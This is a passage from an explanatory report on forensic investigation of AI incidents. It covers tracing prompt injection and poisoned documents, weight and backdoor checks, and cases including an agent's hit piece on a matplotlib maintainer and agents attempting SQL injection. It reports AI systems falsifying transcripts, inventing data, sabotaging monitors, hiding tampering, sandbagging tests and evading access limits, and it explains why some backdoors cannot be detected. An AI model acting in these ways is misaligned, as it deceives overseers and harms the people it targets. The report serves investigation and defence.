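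OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. Their private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty, so they paraphrased others. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

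They needed that access because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, did most of the analysis. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

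The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, Fortune (2026) reported. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. The comparison fits the time and access allowed, but it fits the evidence less well, because OpenAI says it moved the model into restricted storage, where another investigator could in principle still examine it.

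Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in their report that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless stood by their conclusions on the seven questions, and praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked. The extra data mattered because the transcripts available on the first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and the investigators discovered the falsified entries on the third visit.

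## Finding outside tampering in inputs, training data and weights

Once investigators have a reliable transcript, they can search it for signs that an outsider caused the harm. An outsider can add text to what the model reads, change the system's settings, alter the model's weights or plant examples in its training data. A company that runs another developer's model can usually check the text and settings itself, but it needs the developer's help to check the weights and training data.

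### Text that neither the user nor the operator wrote

The search for a prompt injection starts with the full context as the model received it, which can differ from what a person sees. The newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had put hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, for example in white or tiny type, as Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) recount in *AttnTrace*. A reader would miss such text, but software that extracts text from the file can pass it on to the model.

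The investigator then labels each passage by its origin. Passages that outsiders could have written are suspect, such as those in retrieved documents, emails, web pages and tool outputs. A good log shows which tool call brought in each suspect passage and which address, file or account it came from.

Most text from outsiders is harmless, and a model may ignore even a hostile instruction. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, therefore treats prompt injection as a question of whether the planted text influenced a later tool call, a change to the agent's memory or an action in the outside world.

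The most direct way to test whether a suspect passage caused the harmful action is to remove it and run the system again, several times because outputs vary between runs. If the harmful action disappears, the passage was probably a cause. But if an attacker planted several copies, the test can miss a passage that contributed, because the remaining copies may still cause the harm. It is therefore safer to remove all the suspect passages together before testing them one at a time.

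### Tracing an answer back to a passage

A context can run to tens of thousands of words, so researchers have built programs that search for the responsible passages. *TracLLM* (2025) describes one that runs the model on different parts of the context and measures how likely it is to give the same answer. This takes several minutes for each answer. AttnTrace, the method of Wang, Geng and colleagues, is faster because it uses *attention weights*. These are numbers inside the model that indicate how much each token (a word or part of a word) influences the processing of a later one. It works as follows:

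1. Split the context into passages of about 100 words. Give the model the instruction, the passages and the answer under investigation.
2. For each token in a passage, average the attention weights that link it to the tokens of the answer, across all parts of the model.
3. Score the passage by the average of its five highest tokens. The other tokens' weights are mostly noise.
4. Repeat the scoring 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the passages, and combine the scores. This helps when several passages push towards the same answer and so divide the model's attention.
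5. Report the five passages with the highest scores.

Wang, Geng and colleagues compared this with other methods on two kinds of attack. They inserted an instruction five times into a long document, and separately planted five false texts in a document store. Precision is the share of reported passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method reported.

| Method | Planted instructions: precision / recall / time | Planted falsehoods: precision / recall / time |
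|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 99% / 81% / 22 s | 95% / 95% / 8 s |
| TracLLM | 94% / 77% / 404 s | 80% / 80% / 135 s |
| Removing one passage at a time | 17% / 13% / 192 s | 27% / 27% / 27 s |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 22% / 17% / 2 s | 68% / 68% / 1 s |

These results are for one dataset of each kind and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Removing one passage at a time did badly, as expected when there are several copies. Asking the model for its sources is also risky because a planted instruction can make it cite the wrong ones. AttnTrace's recall of 81% for planted instructions understates its accuracy, because the method reports only five passages and the five copies sometimes spread over more.

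AttnTrace reports five passages even if nobody has tampered with anything. It ranks text by influence, so a harmless document could come first. To decide whether a passage is malicious, Wang, Geng and colleagues passed the top three to DataSentinel, a program that detects injected instructions. When DataSentinel examined whole long contexts, it raised a false alarm on every clean one. When it examined only the top three passages, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the type of attack.

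Outsiders can't see the attention weights of a commercial model, so they have to use an open model as a stand-in. When Llama 3.1 8B traced answers that GPT-5 had given, its recall was 92%. Removing the passages it reported cut the rate at which GPT-5 gave the attacker's intended answer from 60% to zero. This drop is better evidence than the recall because it was measured on the model under investigation. AttnTrace also worked on one of the papers with hidden instructions, which GPT-4o-mini had strongly recommended accepting. It searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first.

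*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for an injected instruction without using the model's answer. The method splits the text where the meaning of neighbouring words changes sharply. It then runs a detector on the opening segments as a group and searches for the earliest segment that makes the group look contaminated. It also checks the text after that segment for material that doesn't fit the rest, since an attacker's instruction often comes with data for the model to process. It removes what it finds and repeats the search until the detector finds nothing more.

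Examining segments in groups matters when an attacker spreads an instruction over several places. Jia and colleagues split an instruction across three product reviews and mixed them with seven honest reviews. In one version of the test, checking each review separately flagged 44% of the honest reviews and missed 32% of the malicious ones, while PromptLocate flagged 1% and missed 2%. A shop could use such a result to find the accounts that posted the malicious reviews, but the result would not show that the instruction had worked. In this version, the model repeated the attacker's complaint for only 30% of the products.

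### Following an agent's actions back to their source

An agent may do harm many steps after it reads the planted text, with legitimate work in between. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. The download page contains a planted instruction. The agent completes the task, but it also registers an attacker's access key and clears its working memory. An auditor who notices only the cleared memory still needs to find the key, because the attacker can continue to use it.

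AgentTracer starts with the suspicious action and works in three stages:

1. *Link the steps.* It goes back to the user's most recent request before the action. It then uses the agent's reasoning text and tool records to connect each step to what prompted it, which may be the request or something the agent read.
2. *Compare them with the request.* It turns the request into a set of permitted actions, targets and conditions. These include steps the user didn't mention, such as finding a file before sending it. It marks every step that breaks one of the limits.
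3. *Work backwards.* It follows the marked steps back from the suspicious action. If the chain begins with material from outside, AgentTracer reports a prompt injection. If it doesn't, the agent may have misunderstood the task or made an error, so AgentTracer reports no injection.

Checking actions against limits derived from the user's request comes close to separating an attack from a malfunction. It doesn't identify misuse, because a harmful action that the user requested would not break those limits.

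Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, which they hid among five months of ordinary records. In 94% of cases, it found the exact log line where the planted text had entered. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it again scored 94%, while Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 70% when asked to trace the attack directly.

Yao and colleagues also ran the first two stages of AgentTracer on 100 logs without attacks. It wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5%. It marked another 25 steps where the agent really had departed from its task, although nobody had attacked it. Such departures are hard cases for an investigator. If an agent misread an innocent web page and deleted a file, the chain of marked steps would begin with outside material, so AgentTracer's rule could label the malfunction a prompt injection. Yao and colleagues did not run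 the final stage on the attack-free logs, so the 3.5% does not measure how often the method mistakes malfunctions for attacks. An investigator should therefore check whether the source AgentTracer identifies contains something an attacker could have planted.

The method also depends on the agent's reasoning text, which can leave out real influences. When Yao and colleagues linked the steps only by their order in time, accuracy in finding the entry point fell from 91% to 74%. They also assume that nobody has altered the log, but transcripts were falsified in the Hugging Face case.

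### False entries in a document store

An attacker who plants a false statement in a document store doesn't have to include an instruction, because the model may simply repeat the statement as a fact. PromptLocate, which looks for instructions, is not designed to find this. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, begins with a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

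1. Retrieve the five documents most relevant to the question, using the system's own search.
2. Ask a language model whether each document pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. Set aside the documents that do, and search the remaining ones again.
4. Stop when the search has produced five documents that don't push towards the answer.

Across three datasets and three kinds of attack, RAGForensics classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of documents correctly. It flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless documents and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. It needs no access to the model's internals, so the company running the system can use it. Accuracy stayed above 96% when Zhang and colleagues added text meant to mislead the language model that judges the documents. The method can't trace attacks that aim to cause random errors instead of one chosen answer.

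The investigator then removes the flagged documents and asks the system the original question again. If it gives the same wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack was not the cause and that the model may have learned something false in training. This conclusion is reasonable if the search found all the poisoned documents.

If the answer changes, a document probably caused the error, but that document could contain an honest mistake. An outdated price list can lead a model to the wrong price just as a forged one can, and RAGForensics prompts its language model to ignore whether the answer is correct. The accuracy tests used only wrong answers produced by attacks, so they don't measure how well it separates forgeries from honest mistakes. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know who added the document, when, and whether the same account added others that support the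 same false answer.

### Changed settings and the Grok prompt

Settings are easier to check if somebody kept an approved copy. The investigator compares the system prompt, tool permissions, filters and model version with the approved copy and notes when each difference appeared. A change made after the first harmful output can't have caused it. Restoring the approved settings and rerunning the system can show whether an earlier change was responsible. The Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to keep an inventory of their prompts, models and datasets, which would give investigators something to compare with.

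In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up South African racial politics and "white genocide" on the social network X. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus ... was 'unauthorised'* (2025) reported that an employee had made the change, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that it had bypassed xAI's review process.

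Comparing the two versions of the prompt could show what changed and when. An investigator would also need the login records, the rules on who could approve a change, and evidence that nobody had approved this one to establish that it was unauthorised. xAI did not say who made the change, as Platformer noted, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account. xAI also stood to benefit from that account, because an unauthorised change puts more of the blame on one person.

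Under the definitions used here, an employee's deliberately harmful change to the prompt would be an attack if the employee had no authority over the prompt, and misuse otherwise. An unapproved change can also be well meant. The Star reported that xAI had blamed its staff in February too, after somebody instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said the employee had thought the change would help and had not checked with anyone. If that is right, the February case looks more like a faulty set-up than an attack.

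After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. Outsiders can now compare versions in xAI's public collection of prompts, but a published prompt is useful as evidence only if it is the one the model received. In July 2025, when Grok produced antisemitic posts, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the history of published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and anyone looking for the cause there would have missed it. Investigators should therefore take the prompt from the request logs whenever they can.

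### Comparing the weights

To check whether someone replaced or altered a model, an investigator computes the hash of the deployed weight file and compares it with the hash of a known good copy. A match shows the two files are the same, provided an intruder could not have altered the reference hash. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend signing the weights as well as hashing them, so that an investigator can verify who vouched for the file. The check should cover the file the system actually loaded and its supporting files, such as the code that prepares the model's input, because an intruder could alter those instead of the weights.

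A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as the operator compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware or training it further on the company's own documents. Investigators can then subtract one set of weights from the other to see where they differ. Small differences throughout the model suggest rounding during compression, while larger differences in a few layers suggest further training or a deliberate edit. These patterns are only clues, since an attacker can also compress a model or train it further.

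The investigator can test whether a difference in the weights matters by restoring the original values, perhaps one group of layers at a time, and running the system again. If the harmful behaviour disappears, the altered weights contributed to it. Deployment records may show who installed the new file and whether that person was allowed to. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that companies set rules in advance on who may deploy new weights. Without such rules, it can be hard to tell whether an intruder or a careless engineer installed the file.

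Without an exact reference copy, an investigator may still be able to tell whether one model derives from another. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to "model-DNA" fingerprinting for this purpose. It could expose an unrelated model substituted for the real one. It would be less helpful for detecting a small malicious edit, because the edited model still derives from the original.

### What backdoor scanners look for

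A model can match the developer's release exactly and still contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it because the tester would have to include the trigger by chance. Scanners look for signs of a backdoor and don't need the trigger in advance. Some search for text that produces the same strange output when added to many unrelated prompts. Others look for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity.

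*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that combines several of these signs. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the poisoned examples used to implant a backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, searches that text for possible triggers, and tests whether each candidate changes the model's attention and outputs in the way a trigger typically does. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of backdoored model. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can reach the model only over the internet can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that makes a coding model write subtly insecure programs would be harder to find.

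A clean model can also react strangely to some pieces of text, so a scanner's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate on clean models. Both rates should come from models similar to the one under investigation. Even then, the detection rate may not hold for a real attack, because researchers usually plant the test backdoors themselves, while an attacker who knows how a scanner works may choose a backdoor that it detects poorly.

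If a scanner finds a trigger, investigators should run the model with and without it to see whether it causes the harmful behaviour. They should also look for the trigger in the incident's context. If it isn't there, the backdoor may be real but is unlikely to have caused this harm.

### Finding the training examples responsible

Investigators who find the trigger for a backdoor may not know who planted it. The training data may help, although the poisoned part can be tiny. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 250 planted documents were enough to give language models a simple backdoor, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. A random sample of the training data would almost certainly miss so few documents, so tracing methods start from the harmful behaviour and work backwards.

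*Poison Forensics* (2022) was an early method of this kind for neural network classifiers. It starts from a model's mistake and sorts the training examples into clusters. It discards a cluster if the model would still make the mistake without it, then repeats this on the remaining examples until only those that probably caused the mistake are left. Zhang and colleagues summarise the procedure as repeated clustering and pruning. It is a counterfactual test on the training data, much like removing a passage from a context.

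Retraining a large language model for each suspected cluster would cost far too much. *Influence functions* avoid this by estimating how the model's output would have changed if a given example had counted for more or less in training. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list them among the methods available to an investigator with the weights and training data. Because the results are estimates, an investigator should use them to choose which examples to test more closely. One option is to retrain a smaller model with and without those examples, although a small model may not learn the behaviour the same way.

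Zhang and colleagues adapted *Poison Forensics* to document stores to compare it with RAGForensics. Their version used a language model to divide the retrieved documents into two groups and then checked which group produced the wrong answer. It was at least 97.8% accurate when the planted documents contained instructions. When they contained plausible falsehoods, its accuracy fell to 67–83%, and it missed 30–63% of the poisoned documents. One likely reason is that plausible falsehoods look more like the honest documents around them, which makes the grouping less reliable. An attacker could likewise try to make poisoned training examples resemble honest ones.

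Investigators who find the responsible examples still have to work out how they got there. A developer who carelessly collected a forum full of bad financial advice could end up with a model that gives bad financial advice, and an attacker could produce the same model on purpose. The strongest evidence of poisoning comes from the examples' history, such as a batch of documents that one account posted shortly before the developer collected them. Carelessness would also be an unlikely explanation for a rare phrase that appears in all the responsible examples and nowhere else in the data.

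### Why a clean scan cannot rule out a backdoor

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice, however good scanners become. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two situations in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

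The first proof concerns investigators who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. The altered model behaves differently from the clean one only when the input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Investigators therefore can't find such an input through more testing unless they can forge a signature.

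The second proof covers investigators who can see all of the weights and the training data. For certain simple kinds of model, the developer can tamper with the random numbers used in training so that no efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained model. If the proof's assumptions hold, no scanner can work for every model and every backdoor. The proof doesn't cover today's large language models, and many attackers will use cruder backdoors that scanners can find.

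A matching hash can rule out changes made to the file after the developer released it, but not earlier poisoning, because the reference copy would contain the same backdoor. The developer's training records may be the only way to investigate earlier poisoning, and they are of little help if the developer planted the backdoor.

A clean scan shows only that one scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect in one file. How much that lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on the scanner's detection rate for the kinds an attacker would plausibly use. Suppose an investigator puts the chance of a backdoor at 10% before scanning, and the scanner would detect 80% of such backdoors and raise no false alarms. A clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If the detection rate is only 20%, the chance is still about 8%. Investigators should therefore report the detection rate with the result,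 and should not restate "the scan found nothing" as "nobody tampered with the model".

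## Establishing what the user or operator intended

If investigators find no sign of outside tampering, somebody authorized to use the system may still have caused the harm. Whether it counts as misuse depends on what that person knew and wanted, which logs don't record directly. Investigators have to infer this from what the person typed, what they did next and what they had been told.

### Account, person and purpose

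Suppose a provider's log shows that someone used an account to ask a model for a convincing email from a bank. The log identifies the account, but the person typing may have been a colleague who knew the owner's password or a thief who stole it. Login addresses, device records and payment details can help connect the account to a person. If a thief sent the request, the account holder intended nothing, and the incident is an attack because someone without authority supplied the model's input.

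Even if the account holder did send the email, its purpose is still uncertain. It could be meant to defraud customers or to train a bank's staff to spot fraud. Investigators should therefore report separately which account acted, who controlled it and what that person wanted, with a confidence level for each.

The law grades what a person knew and wanted. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, has four levels. For an operator whose agent deletes another company's data, they would be:

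- *Purpose:* the operator wanted the data deleted.
- *Knowledge:* the operator wanted something else, such as free storage space, but was practically certain that the agent would delete the data.
- *Recklessness:* the operator knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of deletion and ignored it.
- *Negligence:* the operator didn't notice such a risk but should have.

Misuse, as defined here, covers harm caused purposely, knowingly or recklessly. An operator who was only negligent has caused a malfunction through faulty set-up, though a court may still order them to pay for it. Telling misuse from malfunction therefore often depends on whether the operator knew of the risk. An earlier accident of the same kind, or a message to a colleague about the danger, is good evidence that they did.

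### What prompts and outputs can show

*The wording and order of prompts* give the most direct evidence of intent. A user may name a victim or ask how to avoid being caught. The order can show a plan taking shape, as when someone asks how ransomware works, then how to get it past a particular company's defences, then how to collect the payment. Curiosity could explain the first question, and a novelist might ask all three. These explanations are less likely if the prompts include details useful only for carrying out the crime, such as the address of a live server.

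A false pretext suggests that the user expected the model to refuse an honest request. But the investigator must first show that the pretext was false. Security professionals often truthfully tell a model that they are testing a client's defences. A real tester should have written permission from the client, so the investigator can ask the client to confirm it.

*Repeated attempts after refusals* show that the user knew the model had declined the request. But models also refuse harmless requests, and a researcher with a legitimate task may try several wordings. The changes between attempts help distinguish these cases. An honest user would add true background information, while removing only the victim's name looks more like concealment.

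Splitting a task across accounts can prevent any one provider from seeing the whole plan. But people also have separate accounts for work and home, or switch accounts when they reach a usage limit. The investigator should check whether the same person controlled the accounts and whether splitting the task hid anything. A usage limit is a poor explanation if each account received a harmless-looking piece of a harmful task.

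What someone did with the output is often stronger evidence of intent than the prompt. Sending a fraudulent email to 400 customers is hard to explain as curiosity. A security researcher who finds a flaw would normally report it to the owner rather than sell the data. Agents make this evidence less useful because the same program may write the email and send it. The investigator then needs to find a step that a person took, such as approving the message or withdrawing the money.

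A stolen account could explain all five patterns, so it makes sense to check for one early.

### The Claude Code espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

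The evidence that people intended the intrusions is fairly strong if Anthropic described its logs accurately. The operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the intrusions into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, so Claude did not see the larger plan. They also approved the important steps, which would be hard to do by accident. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing a program to exploit it, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the break-in. In another, a person approved which stolen data to take.

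Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It bases this on the pace, number and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations a second, too fast for a person to direct one by one. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the percentages. In its examples, people worked for minutes and Claude for hours, so people's share might be smaller if measured by time and much larger if measured by important decisions. The percentages also matter little for judging intent, because a person who picks a victim and approves the theft intends it even if a program does nearly all the work.

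Anthropic's report gives no evidence connecting the accounts to China, or the people behind them to a government. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" in the link to the Chinese state. It also quotes a security consultant who complained that the report contained no "attribution hint". The consultant also found no *indicators of compromise*, which are traces such as network addresses or file hashes that other organisations can search for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report left outsiders little to check and described things that existing tools could already do.

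These criticisms weaken the claim about China more than the finding of misuse. Anthropic described the behaviour that led it to conclude that people were directing the intrusions, though outsiders can't check the logs. But it published only its conclusion about the link to the Chinese state. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting a source, but readers can't assess the claim. An insurer might need to, because some policies exclude hostile acts by states.

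Claude's account of the campaign was also unreliable, because Claude sometimes invented data or claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. An investigator could use such a transcript as evidence of what the operators were trying to steal, but would need the victims' records to establish what they got.

### The article about a matplotlib maintainer

The people in the espionage case approved the harmful steps, but when an agent harmed someone's reputation in February 2026, it was unclear whether anybody had approved it. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. An article of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. According to Willison, the agent replied to the rejection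 with a link to the article.

In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered two main explanations for the hit piece. Somebody might have told the agent to retaliate, or the agent might have done so on its own because of its "soul" document, a file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. Both the owner and the agent can edit this file.

Activity records from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, showed that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours into that period. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was running autonomously at the time, but recognised that its owner could have told it at the start to hit back at anyone who got in its way.

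He asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and prove ownership by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would be a sensible test of who controls an account, but it could not show who wanted the article.

The operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account. They had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. They gave it little supervision, often answering its questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. After the agent reported negative feedback, they told it to "act more professional".

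The operator's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not", but an investigator would want to ask them.

The operator also shared the soul document, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" if it was right and to champion free speech. Another instruction was not to be "an asshole", which is some evidence against a plan to harass people. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added.

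Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These percentages are his own judgement, and he was the victim of the attack. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which makes it less likely that the operator wanted to cause trouble. But the operator had a reason to play down their role, could have invented the soul document, and could have sent the agent instructions at any point in the 59 hours.

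The agent's transcripts might have settled much of this. They would probably have shown any order to write the article, and they should have recorded the agent's own edits to the soul document. If the line about not standing down was not among those edits, a person probably wrote it. Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub.

If the operator ordered or approved the article, the incident was misuse. If they did neither, it may have been a malfunction, but only if they did not know the risk of letting a combative agent publish without review. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but generally only when a person believed something was very likely true and took steps to avoid confirming it. Telling an agent not to ask questions does not meet that standard.

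The operator's intent may also change over time. The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared and didn't explain why. Once they knew what it had published, they could no longer claim to be unaware of the harm the article was still doing.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Shambaugh had to wait for the operator to come forward. Chocron and colleagues propose a way for an authority, such as the police or a website's abuse team, to find the account behind an agent that uses a model on a provider's servers. It relies on a *canary*, a recognisable signal planted in something the agent will read:

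1. The authority plants the canary, for example in a reply to a scam message, and notes when the agent reads it.
2. It gives the provider the canary and a narrow period to search.
3. The provider searches its logs for sessions in which the model received the canary.
4. The provider reviews the accounts behind the matching sessions. It can then warn or suspend an account, or pass the details to the authority through a legal process.

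For an operator who isn't hiding, the canary can be an unusual piece of text, such as a made-up reference number. In the experiments, the search found every reference number planted in a conversation. Any long enough passage can also work if it is unique within the search period. In principle, a provider could have searched for Shambaugh's message rejecting the code, although several providers might have had to look.

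An operator who is hiding can have another program reword everything before it reaches the provider. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested canaries that depend on meaning or style, such as the caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Each is common, so the authority secretly picks a combination from a longer list. The provider looks for sessions that contain at least a set number of them. With five planted, the results were:

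| | Web pages | Conversations | Hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries needed for a match | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Marked sessions found | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rewording | 96.2% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
| Found after rewriting aimed at the listed canaries | 93.9% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | 10.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

In this table, each web page counts as one session. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

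Rewriting aimed at the canaries worked well in conversations, but it can make the agent worse at its task. In separate hacking tests with more canaries, it cut the share of exercises the agent solved from 39% to 17% in one set of runs and from 31% to 9% in another.

If 10,000 conversations took place during the search period, even a 1.5% rate of false matches would produce about 150 wrong matches for one right one. A stricter version, which plants nine canaries and requires six for a match, would cut the wrong matches to about 20, but it found only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the matches as candidates for review. The authority could also plant a new combination of canaries and see which account matches again.

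The method can't find agents that run on their operator's own hardware, and a planted canary works only if the agent is still reading. Even a correct match identifies only an account. The account's prompts and payment records may then help establish who controlled it and what they wanted.

### What outsiders can learn from public traces

Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, investigates agents without access to their operators' logs. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) draws on public records from a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access. Between May and June 2026, they also tried to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

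Cable and colleagues linked the last two attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They did not make the same direct link for the university. They found no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but the public records were incomplete.

Public traces can sometimes reveal the task an agent was working on. On 17 June 2026, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. One tried a simple *SQL injection*, which adds text to a request in the hope that the database will run it as a command. Cable, Chiu and colleagues showed in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) that the requests fitted a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google test of web research, even though the injection attempt looks like the work of a hacker. The question was which of four states had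 the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying.

More than 10,000 of the requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used search terms that matched the question. Anyone could add such a tag, so on its own it would be weak evidence of OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI's own disclosure is much stronger evidence. DiMolfetta (2026) reported it on 25 September in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*.

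The match with the test question suggests that nobody asked the agents to hack anything, which would make the attempt a malfunction. Some of the evidence is still missing. In the 40 seconds before the injection, the agents tried odd state numbers such as −1 and 999, and Cable and colleagues could not tell why without the agents' reasoning. The requests also don't include the system prompt, which might have encouraged or forbidden such tactics. A finding of recklessness would depend on whether anyone at OpenAI knew its agents behaved this way and let them continue, and the requests can't show that either.

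Similar behaviour between agents is not enough to identify their operator. Agents searching for old divorce records sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI.

By mid-October 2026, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed five reports, two of them marked "Model and operator unknown". In one of these, an agent had spread a program across 42 web addresses to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. The split could have been an attempt to hide the program, or a way to fit it within a limit on the length of a web address. Another report names models, including Grok 4.5 and MiniMax M3, that had tried to get past website restrictions during public benchmark runs. Many people can run the same model, so its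 name alone doesn't identify the person responsible.

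## Telling a confused model from one that knowingly broke the rules

If a model chose a harmful action and the evidence points to neither misuse nor attack, investigators still need to know whether the model misunderstood its task or broke a rule it understood. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug into the program that monitors it. The agent may have been trying to disable its monitor, or it may have made a mistake while trying to speed the program up. A filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them would probably prevent the mistake from recurring. But an agent that wanted to escape monitoring might find a way around the filter, so the company would need stricter and more expensive controls.

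Researchers call this kind of investigation *model incrimination* or *model forensics*, although it can also clear a model. They call an action a *mistake* if the model caused harm without realising it, and *misalignment* if the model knowingly went against the user's wishes.

### Forming hypotheses and testing them

Singh and colleagues first read transcripts, especially the chain of thought, to find possible explanations for a model's behavior. Because the reasoning may omit the real cause, they then test these explanations by changing one part of the prompt or environment. The most useful changes are those for which competing explanations predict different results. For example, if an agent sabotaged a slow monitor, replacing it with a fast one can test whether the agent was trying to speed up its program or escape monitoring. The agent should sabotage the fast monitor only if it was trying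 to escape monitoring.

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so Singh and colleagues rely on agreement between experiments with different weaknesses. They practised on four situations, using open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot (Kimi) and DeepSeek:

| What the model did | What the researchers changed | How often it then did so |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, asked to improve a funding email, told investors that the company's main client was spying on an ethnic minority | They removed the ethically troubling details | 35%, down from 65% |
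| DeepSeek R1 concealed that an earlier copy of itself had tampered with a test | They said that a whistleblowing employee had done it | 7.4%, down from 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking read a secret number from a file instead of working it out | They presented the test as a casual game | 56.5%, down from 76.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in a maths test | They made it clearer that the user had not asked for this | 6.3% |

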